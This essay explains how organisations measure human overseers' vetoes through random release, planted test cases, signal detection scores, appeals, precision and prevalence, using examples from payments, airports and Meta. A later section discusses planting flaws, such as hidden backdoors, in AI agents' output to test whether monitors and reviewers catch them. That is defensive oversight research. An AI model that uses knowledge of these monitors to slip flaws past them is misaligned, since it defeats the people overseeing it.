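The cost may look smaller as a share of everything an organisation earns. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulates debt collection and finds that choosing at random in 8% of decisions lowered the collector's score, which covers all decisions, by about 0.5%. By a similar measure, the 36 lost by releasing A's payments is about 4% of the 835 that A's caseload yields.

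### The vetoes nearest the cutoff

A random sample of all of A's vetoes shows whether they are worthwhile as a group. To find out whether A's threshold is right, the bank should look at the vetoed payments that A almost approved.

In the earlier example, A vetoed everything above 1% risk. The average veto looked worthwhile, but A should have approved the 100 slightly-off payments. A manager would find this out by releasing a random sample from that group alone.

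| Pile | Risk | Average cost of releasing one payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 70% | 13.70 |
| Odd | 15% | 2.15 |
| Slightly off | 3% | −0.37 |

The last figure is negative because the bank gains, on average, by releasing a payment that it shouldn't have blocked. Testing the nearest vetoes therefore has no net cost when an overseer is too strict.

If A keeps to the 4.8% threshold, the odd payments are the ones nearest the cutoff. The bank could release eight of those 40 and one of the 20 alarming ones for about 31, which is less than the cost of releasing six chosen at random from all 60. It would learn more about whether A should veto odd payments. It would learn less about how much harm A prevented in total, because with only one alarming payment released, it would estimate that either none or all of the 20 were harmful, when the true number is 14.

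The bank can discover that an overseer is too lenient without releasing any vetoed payments, by checking the riskiest payments the overseer approved. If more than 4.8% of those turn out harmful, the threshold is too high.

Small errors in a threshold are hard to detect either way. It takes about a thousand outcomes to reliably distinguish a 3% risk from a 4.8% risk, so one analyst's record will reveal only large mistakes.

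### What wrongly declined payments cost

Many businesses guess how many good payments they turn away. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 65% of merchants put their false positives at between 2% and 10% of online orders. The survey covered 1,278 professionals in 37 countries, according to the Merchant Risk Council (2026), a trade association that helped produce it. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the previous year's edition, in which merchants rejected 5.0% of orders for any reason, as Lokmat Times' *Real-time payments surge as global e-Commerce fraud rates ease* reported. A merchant who rejects 5% of orders can't wrongly reject 10% of them. Some respondents may have given the share of their rejected orders that were good, instead of the share of all orders that were wrongly rejected.

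People still make many of these decisions. Merchants in the Visa survey screen 21% of orders by hand and decline 18% of those, or nearly 4% of all orders.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports a much lower figure: Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe sells Radar, but it also has far better data than a merchant filling in a survey. The article also reports that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures describe the same payments, Radar wrongly blocks about one payment in every 1,000 and correctly blocks at most about one, so at most about half of its vetoes stop a fraud.

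Central banks have firmer figures for the fraud that gets through than for the good payments that are blocked. OSMP (2026), France's payment-security observatory, which a deputy governor of the central bank chairs, put card fraud at €47 per €100,000 spent in 2025. OSMP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a rate of €53 for 2024, and €155 for card payments over the internet. Fraud is easier to count because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges and banks record the disputes, while a customer whose good payment fails may use another card without reporting the mistake.

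This makes it hard to tell whether stricter controls do harm. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined British measures against scams in which criminals trick people into sending them money. It concluded that stronger controls seem to have added friction to payments in some cases, but found limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or businesses. That is mildly reassuring, though we would also expect limited evidence if people seldom reported the harm.

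Estimates of the worldwide cost differ too much to be very useful. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts it at $213 billion in 2025, while *Payment Optimization in the Digital Era*, a marketing page from the bank PNC, puts it at $443 billion a year, or nearly 70 times the losses from actual fraud. That ratio implies worldwide fraud losses of a little over $6 billion, which seems too low, since France alone lost about €1.2 billion in 2025.

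The cost of a wrong veto also depends on whose losses are counted. PYMNTS's *Banks Find Debit's Real Cost in False Declines and Manual Fixes* estimates that a bank that wrongly declines 50,000 debit-card payments loses about $12,000 in fees, or 24 cents per payment. Suppose a fraudulent payment would lose $100. If the bank counts only the 24 cents it earns on a good payment, it should veto any payment with more than a 0.24% chance of fraud. If it instead counts a $5 benefit to the customer and the shop, the threshold should be 4.8%. Random release can show how many good payments a bank blocks, but the bank still has to decide whose losses to count.

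### Inspecting cases that would have passed

Tax offices use the reverse design, which tests approvals instead of vetoes. They pick some returns at random, including ones that look ordinary, and examine them closely.

In a Danish experiment, tax inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports that people failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that employers and banks also reported to the tax office, but about 40% of the income that only they reported. An office that audited only suspicious returns couldn't have measured either rate for taxpayers as a whole. Both figures are probably too low, since inspectors don't find everything.

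Insurers have a similar problem because they typically investigate the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can mislead them about what fraud looks like. It recommends selecting each claim for investigation with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, so that insurers sometimes investigate unsuspicious claims too.

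Suppose an insurer investigates the 100 most suspicious of 10,000 claims and finds 40 frauds. It then inspects 500 of the other 9,900 at random and finds ten more. That implies about 198 frauds among the 9,900, so the 100 most suspicious claims contained only 40 of about 238 frauds, or 17%. If the insurer had inspected only those 100 claims, it might have concluded that its screening worked well.

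A bank could find harmful approvals that no customer has noticed yet by inspecting approved payments at random, but it would need to inspect a lot of them. Five of A's 940 approved payments were harmful, and an inspector who examined 94 at random would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Still, an inspection takes only the inspector's time and whatever trouble it causes the customer, so a bank can inspect far more approved payments than it can release vetoed ones.

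### When release is indefensible

Stripe could set a budget for its test because fraud losses can be counted in money, but the company running such a test may not bear those losses. Manapat explains that when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent charge, the shop usually has to return the money after it has already shipped the goods. A payment company that lets a suspicious charge through to learn something ought to repay the shop.

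Some losses can't be compensated. If a moderator blocks a post that gives a woman's home address to people who have threatened her, publishing it to check the moderator's judgement would endanger her without her agreement. Releasing a defendant whom a bail judge believes to be violent would likewise put other people at risk without their agreement. The law also forbids some of these tests. For example, a bank can't let a payment to a sanctioned company go through to check whether blocking it was right.

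Refusing to test vetoes can also harm people. If most of a moderator's vetoes block harmless posts, the moderator will keep silencing people needlessly until someone finds out. This is a good argument for releasing cases near the cutoff. At the cutoff, approval and veto are equally good on average, so choosing between them at random loses nothing. Doctors justify randomised trials in a similar way, because experts don't yet know which treatment is better. The argument is weaker the more confident the overseer was in the veto, and it holds only if the cutoff gives proper weight to the people who would be harmed.

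Letting a random sample of vetoed actions go ahead is also a poor way to measure how often vetoes prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose 1% of the commands an engineer vetoes would have wiped a hospital's records. If the hospital ran a random 100 of the vetoed commands, it would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong and a 63% chance of losing its records.

### Safer substitutes

An organisation that can't accept letting a vetoed action go ahead in full may be able to allow a weaker form, such as one it can reverse. For example, it can save a copy of a system before running an AI agent's command and restore the copy if something breaks. This reveals any damage the command does to the system. But the test still isn't safe if the command sends private data to a stranger, because restoring the system won't bring the data back.

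A bank can also delay a payment for two days and send it unless somebody reports a problem. This would catch only the frauds that people notice within those two days. Manapat says cardholders may take two months to dispute a charge, and Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes to arrive before it used payments to train a model. Honest customers also have to wait, and if the plumber refuses to start work until the money arrives, the delay does some of the same harm as a veto.

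Limited release means allowing a smaller version of a vetoed action. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) considers a lender who offers a small loan to an applicant it would otherwise reject. An applicant who defaults on the small loan is a bad risk, but one who repays it might still have defaulted on the full amount. If 30 of 100 rejected applicants would default on a full loan and only 18 of those 30 default on a small one, the lender will underestimate the risk of lending to the applicants it rejects. An interview is similarly a limited version of hiring someone. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) judges ways of screening applicants by whether those interviewed received and accepted offers, which doesn't show how well they would have done the job.

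Simulating the release of a vetoed action avoids the harm, as when programmers set a test machine's clock forward to the year 2000. But some simulations test less than they seem to. When a business writes a new blocking rule, Stripe shows which past payments the rule would have matched and how many of those payments were disputed by customers. Those payments all went through, so the business can use this test, like contraction, only to judge stricter rules.

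Traders can come closer to observing the missing outcome, because they can still see market prices after declining a trade. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) tracks the market after a trading program rejects a trade, to see how the trade would have gone. It acknowledges that this record isn't quite the missing outcome. The prices come from a market in which the program didn't buy, and a large enough purchase would have changed them.

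## Testing overseers with planted cases

A bank can also test its analysts without having to let real thefts through by using *planted cases*, which it invents itself. For example, it can slip a forged invoice into an analyst's queue. The bank knows the right answer, and its software can cancel the payment if the analyst approves it. If A stops 40 of 50 forged invoices, A's catch rate on forged invoices is about 80%, and nobody has to guess what would have happened if a vetoed payment had gone through.

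Airports rely on planted cases because real bombs are too rare to judge security officers by. An officer may inspect bags for a whole career without encountering a bomb, so their record looks the same whether or not they would have noticed one.

### Projecting weapons into luggage

*Threat image projection* is software that adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without the added picture; otherwise, staff search the bag. The screener's score is the share of projected threats they reported. European rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their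 scores.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners. They wanted to know how many images it takes before a score depends more on the screener than on luck, since one screener may be shown an obvious gun and another a bomb behind a laptop. They split each screener's results randomly into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gave the *reliability* of the scores, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between screeners.

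Reliability rises predictably with the number of images. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The airport's data fitted this formula closely.

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed, on average | In the first half-year | In the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 | 93 | 189 |
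| 0.8 | Decisions about one person | 214 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Ideal for decisions about one person | 481 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 projected threats in six months, which was usually enough for a reliability of 0.8. The number needed doubled over the four years because the average score rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners to differ. They may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since each type of machine had only about 1,000. The data couldn't separate the two explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

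A bank would struggle to plant this many cases. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of bags, so a screener who saw 345 threats in six months would have checked about 12,000 bags. A handles only 1,000 payments a year, and adding 125 forged invoices would raise the share of harmful payments in A's queue from 2.5% to 13%. The bank might need fewer planted cases if its analysts differ more than the screeners did, and it could combine results from several years or test a whole team.

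### Smuggling real weapons past the screeners

A reliable score may still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting added pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with about 1,200 *covert tests*, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their luggage. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which is the difference between catching 79% of items and catching about 85%.

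This is good evidence that the projection scores measure something real, though an earlier study by Mitroff and others found a link in one dataset and none in another. The scores are less useful for estimating how many real weapons a screener would find, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items.

Covert tests are closer to the real job and also cover searches by hand, but auditors can't run many of them. The screeners in the comparison averaged 2.5 covert tests each over the four years, against about 1,000 projected threats. An airport therefore needs both kinds of test. Screeners who see weapons only as projections may also learn the dangerous habit of assuming that a suspicious bag is safe when the machine reports that it added nothing to it.

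### The screener who flags every bag

Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the system reported only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. The score therefore counted only how many projected threats a screener caught.

If the score counts only the planted threats a screener catches, a screener who flags every bag gets a perfect score. Other screeners can raise their scores by flagging more bags when they are unsure. An airport that rewards this score therefore encourages screeners to flag harmless bags, which lengthens queues. Similarly, a bank that plants only forged invoices and rewards analysts for catching them encourages them to block legitimate invoices, such as a plumber's.

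The remedy is to plant harmless cases too. Airports can do this by preparing complete X-ray images, some with a weapon and some without. The harmless cases should look alarming, since ordinary ones are easy to approve. A bank might plant a large, urgent payment to a new foreign account, with genuine paperwork that an analyst could confirm by phone. An analyst who blocks everything that looks odd will then block the genuine payments as often as the forged ones.

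The simplest score from such a test is the catch rate minus the false-veto rate. An analyst who blocks 80% of the forged payments and 10% of the genuine ones scores 70 points. Someone who ignores the evidence will score zero on average, however often they veto. The genuine payments in the test all look alarming, so the analyst's false-veto rate over a normal day is probably much lower than 10%.

The difference still depends on the threshold. A's score over the whole caseload was 76 points with a veto threshold of 4.8% risk and 78 points with a threshold of 1%, even though the stricter policy did less good. Vetoing another group of actions raises the score whenever the group is riskier than average, because it then contains a larger share of all the harmful actions than of all the harmless ones. The score is therefore highest when the threshold equals the base rate, regardless of how much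 harm each kind of error does.

### Sensitivity and bias

*Signal detection theory* can separate an overseer's skill from their threshold for vetoing. It assumes that every case causes the overseer some alarm, and that the overseer vetoes when the alarm passes a cutoff. Alarm varies from case to case, but is higher on average for harmful cases than for harmless ones. In the usual version, alarm follows a bell curve for each kind of case, and the two curves have the same width. The overseer's *sensitivity*, written *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

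To calculate it, let *z*(*x*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of the curve below it. Then

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-veto rate).

For a catch rate of 80% and a false-veto rate of 10%, this is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. The false-veto rate puts the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the average harmless case, and the catch rate puts the average harmful case 0.84 standard deviations above the cutoff.

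The *bias* is the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the two averages:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-veto rate)].

Here the bias is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or 0.22. A positive bias means the overseer leans towards approval, and a negative bias means they lean towards a veto.

| Catch rate | False-veto rate | Difference | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1% | 57 points | 2.12 | 0.81 |
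| 80% | 10% | 70 points | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 20% | 70 points | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 | −1.28 |

The top three rows could describe one overseer on three days with three different thresholds. The last row is a reflexive vetoer.

The assumption of equal widths seems to be false for luggage. According to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, recent studies suggest that the width for harmless bags is only about 0.6 times the width for bags with weapons. If that held for the bank, an analyst who became more lenient and cut the false-veto rate from 10% to 3% would catch 68% of forgeries, and their *d*′ would rise from 2.12 to 2.36 with no change in skill. Buser recommends *d*ₐ, a measure that allows for unequal widths.

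Small tests also make *d′* imprecise. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) consider a reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of clean work. They calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases would have a margin of error of about ±0.5. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the margin falls to about ±0.3. When overseers seldom block harmless cases, a bank should therefore include more harmless planted cases than harmful ones.

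### From a test score to prevented harm

A catch rate from planted cases lets us estimate how many of the 60 payments A vetoed were harmful. If A also catches 80% of real harmful payments, the five that A missed are the other 20%, so there were about 25 harmful payments and A stopped 20. In general, an overseer with catch rate *c* (here not the bias) prevents *c*/(1 − *c*) harms for each one they miss. If B catches only 6% of the planted forgeries, B's five misses imply B prevented about 0.3 harms.

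This estimate is rough. A caught 40 of the 50 planted forgeries, so A's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which means A may have stopped between 10 and 40 harmful payments. Allowing for luck in the five misses would widen that range.

It also assumes that planted cases are as hard as real ones. A screener who catches 90% of projected threats seems to find nine threats for every one missed. At the 79% catch rate from the covert tests, the screener would find fewer than four for every one missed.

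### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Professional screeners and radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's bias moved towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity) hardly changed. This estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift larger, presumably because nearly every message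 confirmed there had been nothing to find.

Part of this shift is sensible. With the same costs as before, an overseer should veto an action when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 20. If half of all actions are harmful, the odds can exceed that level even when the evidence points towards harmlessness. If one in 100 is harmful, the evidence has to favour harm by about five to one to justify a veto. An ideal overseer with a *d′* of 2.12 would catch 99% of harmful actions when half of all actions are harmful, but only 62% when one in 100 is. A higher miss rate is therefore a fault only if it is higher than the costs justify.

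Planting cases makes targets more common, so it should reduce the bias. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing people to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped people find rare targets was a burst of images in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This remedy also increased false alarms.

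In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays that all contained a T, and showed students the answer after each one, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In another experiment, planting raised the share of targets found from 69% to 74% whether or not students learned the answers. Planting therefore seems to work mainly by making targets feel more common.

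The absence of extra false alarms is encouraging, but few people mistake an L for a T once they have looked at it, whereas a genuine payment can resemble a theft however long an analyst looks. A stricter analyst will therefore block more genuine payments. Suppose 125 planted forgeries lead an analyst with a *d′* of 2.12 to behave as if 13% of payments were harmful instead of 2.5%. If the analyst chooses the best cutoff for each rate, their catch rate on real payments rises from 77% to 94%, but their false-veto rate rises from 8% to 30%. On A's caseload, their gain over approving everything would drop from 304 to 182. An airport may welcome this effect, since a missed bomb is much worse than a bag search. A bank should plant fewer cases or tell its analysts how many it plants.

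### Unrealistic cases and suspected tests

Some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found visible flaws or an implausible scene in 34% of the images they examined. The figure was 8% for weapons inside bags and 65% for weapons on loose items in a tray. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb might float at an angle above a laptop. A screener can catch such an image by noticing its flaws, without being good at finding weapons.

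An airport that prepares whole images in advance can throw out the bad ones. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find. According to Buser and colleagues, that study found reliable scores for checked luggage, where the airport used whole images, but not for cabin bags, where it projected threats into images of real bags. The better images may explain this, but so may the cabin screeners' high scores, which left little room for differences between them.

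A bank's forgeries could be recognisable in similar ways. If they all name companies that don't appear in any register, analysts will learn to check the register and will catch every planted case, but miss a thief who uses a real company. The bank can check for this by comparing how often analysts catch new planted cases and old ones. A much higher catch rate on the old ones suggests that analysts recognise them.

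People may also work harder when they suspect a test. For this reason, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that planted flaws probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The results are less distorted if analysts can't tell the planted cases from the rest, because they have to treat every payment as a possible test. Analysts who feel tricked may resent it, so a bank should tell them that it plants cases, even if it hides which ones.

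### Planting errors in AI output

People who review the work of AI systems face the screener's problem whenever serious errors are rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call *canaries*, in an agent's output. Anthropic similarly inserted dangerous commands into its paid testers' work.

In a controlled experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent produced correct code on some tasks, and on others either a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, or a visible fault, which made them fail. Participants readily noticed the visible faults, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

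The tasks with correct code strengthen the design because they would expose a participant who distrusted everything. The results suggest that a company should plant errors that trigger no warning, or it will learn only whether its reviewers notice warnings. Asking reviewers how carefully they checked would be a poor substitute for planting errors.

Planted errors can also vary in how subtle they are. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reported illegal posts with help from an AI system that suggested which law a post broke. Each person who had this help saw one correct suggestion and one wrong one. The wrong one might name a closely related law, an overly broad one, or an irrelevant one. A reviewer who rejects an irrelevant law may still accept a closely related one, so a test with only irrelevant laws would overstate how well reviewers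 catch errors.

In a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues say AI companies should plant flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, and report the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that American regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples with known results alongside those of real patients. They found that no AI company had run or published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

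The share of planted flaws that monitors and reviewers catch together would measure how well the whole system works, but not how well the reviewers do their part. At Anthropic, for example, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50. A planted flaw could easily go undetected because no reviewer saw it. To judge the reviewers, the company would have to separately count the planted flaws that reached them.

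The report also suggests planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many of them senior staff override. Someone who overrides every proposal would get a perfect score, like the screener who flags every bag, so the company should plant sound proposals as well.

A company should also test its reviewers without their usual tools. Gan and Gan describe an invented organisation whose staff catch 91% of errors with an automatic checker and 50% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Planting errors only while the checker is running would not reveal the second figure. Skills may also fade while people rely on a tool. In a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in doctors'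 effort may explain some of the fall.

### Harms nobody thought to plant

Gan and Gan say that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds planted, so planted cases cannot test for a harm that nobody has imagined. A bank's analyst might catch every forged invoice the bank plants and still approve a kind of fraud that criminals invented last month. Another analyst might be unusually good at noticing new frauds, but the test would give no credit for it.

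Planting may also steer attention. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted display contained the same letter, students became better at finding only that letter. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was planted more often. Students didn't become significantly worse at finding the letter that was never planted, but an analyst with a fixed amount of time for each payment might become worse at finding kinds of problems that are never planted.

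A bank can reduce the problem by paying an outsider to invent frauds its analysts haven't seen and scoring these separately from familiar ones. If an analyst catches 90% of the familiar frauds and 30% of the new ones, more training on familiar frauds such as forged invoices is unlikely to help much. The outsider is still guessing what thieves might try, so the bank also needs to recheck the real payments its analysts have judged.

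## Second reviews and appeals in content moderation

An organisation can recheck real decisions by having someone else judge the same cases. This works well in content moderation because a removed post still exists, so a colleague can read it and decide whether it broke the rules.

A second moderator can't see what a removed post would have done either. If the post urged people to gather outside a politician's house, the second moderator can confirm that the rules forbid such posts, but can't tell whether anyone would have turned up. A second review therefore checks whether the post was *violating*, meaning that it broke a rule, rather than whether it would have caused harm. The rules are mostly the companies' own. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms and conditions, as opposed to removing content reported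 as illegal. If those rules are bad, a moderator could apply them perfectly and still prevent little harm.

### Appeals and restored posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes how many posts it removes or covers with a warning, how many of those decisions people appeal, and how many posts it restores. Dividing the restored posts by the appeals does not give a reliable error rate. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) warns against treating appeals as a measure of accuracy, and its *Restored content* (2022) explains some of the difficulties. Meta may restore a post in April that its author appealed in March, so the appeal and the restoration can fall in different reporting periods. It also restores posts that nobody appealed, such as copies of a post that somebody else appealed, or posts with a malicious link that has since become safe, where the removal may have been right at the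 time.

A bigger problem is that users choose whether to appeal. Suppose a moderator removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and the staff who hear appeals are always right.

| How authors respond | Wrongly removed posts appealed | Rightly removed posts appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They appeal mostly when they feel sure of winning | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| The form is long and few expect an answer | 10 | 40 | 20% |
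| Appealing takes one click | 80 | 450 | 15% |

The moderator made the same decisions in every row. If the reversal rate fell from 53% to 20% because authors gave up appealing, a manager might wrongly credit the moderator. The one-click system has the lowest reversal rate and corrects the most mistakes.

The procedure for hearing appeals also affects how often they succeed. At Meta, one reviewer is enough to uphold a removal, but if that reviewer disagrees with it, a second reviewer decides. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, a wrongly removed post has only an 81% chance of being restored on appeal. Meta also says it can't always review everything in busy periods.

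The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a right to challenge a platform's decision, both with the platform and before an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally. On the blogging platform Tumblr, Automattic approved 42% of users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Roughly 50 million internal reversals are a good reason to have an appeals system. But none of these percentages is an error rate, and the 52% comes from the very few people willing to take a dispute to an outside body.

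If a platform rewards moderators for having few reversals, they can keep the number low by approving anything doubtful, because people don't appeal when their own posts are approved. Meta lets people who reported a post appeal when it stays up, but leaves these appeals out of its enforcement report. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, accepts disputes about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Counting both kinds of appeal would make the incentive fairer, though the result would still depend on who complains.

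### Rechecking a random sample of removals

A platform can avoid the problem of self-selection by choosing which removals to recheck. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples the content it acted on, has people label each item as violating or not, and calculates the share that broke the rules. This share is veto precision, with "violating" in place of "harmful". The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives mid-2026 figures of about 91% for Facebook and about 92% for Instagram.

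Meta reported the 2025 result both as a share of removals, of which about one in ten was a mistake, and as a share of all posts, of which fewer than one in 1,000 were removed by mistake. The second figure is close to the false-veto rate, since almost all posts are harmless. It looks much better than the first, but it would be low for almost any moderator. Meta removed less than 1% of posts, so the figure would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake.

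An overall precision figure also depends on what people post. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but fewer than ten million pieces of content that incite violence. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and eight million inciting posts with 75% precision. Overall precision would be 94.5%, even though a quarter of the removals for incitement were wrong. A wave of obvious spam would raise the overall figure even if nobody judged posts any better. Meta therefore estimates the number of mistakes separately for each type of violation and adds them up.

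Precision says nothing about violating posts that moderators approved.

### Prevalence

To measure what moderators miss, platforms estimate *prevalence*, the share of violating content in a random sample of what people saw. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Because the sample is drawn from views rather than posts, a post that a million people saw counts far more than one that ten people saw.

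Prevalence doesn't depend on complaints, so it includes violations that nobody reported. It also includes views of a post before a moderator removed it, so it partly measures how quickly moderators act. But it can fall because people post fewer violations, and a platform can lower it by removing more posts. A moderator who deletes every post about a war will remove the gory ones that break the rules, along with many that don't. Rewarding low prevalence therefore favours removal, just as rewarding few reversals favours approval.

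A platform can't calculate a catch rate from prevalence and precision, because prevalence is a share of views, and removed posts never received the views they would have had if left up. To work out what share of violating views its moderators prevented, the platform would have to guess how far each removed post would have spread.

Prevalence is also so low that small changes in labelling matter. If 0.1% of views are of violating posts and labellers mistakenly mark another 0.1% as violating, the estimate doubles. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that affected how they labelled the samples. Meta also said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If a platform uses similar AI systems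 to remove posts and to label the samples, both may miss the same posts, which would make prevalence look lower than it is.

### Meta's change of policy in 2025

Meta's recent figures show how these measures can move in opposite directions. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and required more confidence before a removal, sometimes with several reviews. By the end of March it had halved mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

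A platform can reduce its mistakes by removing less. If Meta had abandoned three-quarters of its removals at random, it would have made 75% fewer mistakes with the same precision. Precision seems to have improved, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to about 91% in 2026, but this is a much smaller change than the 75% drop in mistakes. The comparison is also rough, because the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks and the later one is worldwide.

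Meanwhile, people on Facebook saw more violent and graphic content.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
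| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share tripled in 18 months. Some of the increase came from a change in labelling, so the true increase was probably smaller. But Meta says its efforts to reduce mistakes caused an increase in the second quarter of 2025. Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of violation.

We would expect fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations if Meta had raised its threshold, and fewer errors of both kinds if better information had improved its skill. Meta raised its threshold and improved its information at the same time, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed. A more recent success is similarly hard to interpret. Meta says that using large language models to close gaps in enforcement reduced the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%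 in the first half of 2026. That would be a gain in skill if the models didn't also remove more harmless pictures, but the headline precision figure can't show whether they did, because it combines every kind of violation.

### A blind second review of both decisions

A fairer test of a moderator uses random samples of both their removals and their approvals. The platform mixes the samples and gives them to a second reviewer who can't see the moderator's decisions.

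| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts rechecked | 200 | 200 |
| Violating posts among them | 180 | 120 |
| Approved posts rechecked | 300 | 300 |
| Violating posts among them | 6 | 15 |
| Estimated violating posts among all 1,000 removals | 900 | 600 |
| Estimated violating posts among all 9,000 approvals | 180 | 450 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Catch rate | 900/1,080 = 83% | 600/1,050 = 57% |
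| False-veto rate | 100/8,920 = 1.1% | 400/8,950 = 4.5% |

F is better on every measure, although both removed the same number of posts. In such a table, a moderator who removes anything doubtful will have a high false-veto rate, and one who approves posts without looking at them will have a low catch rate.

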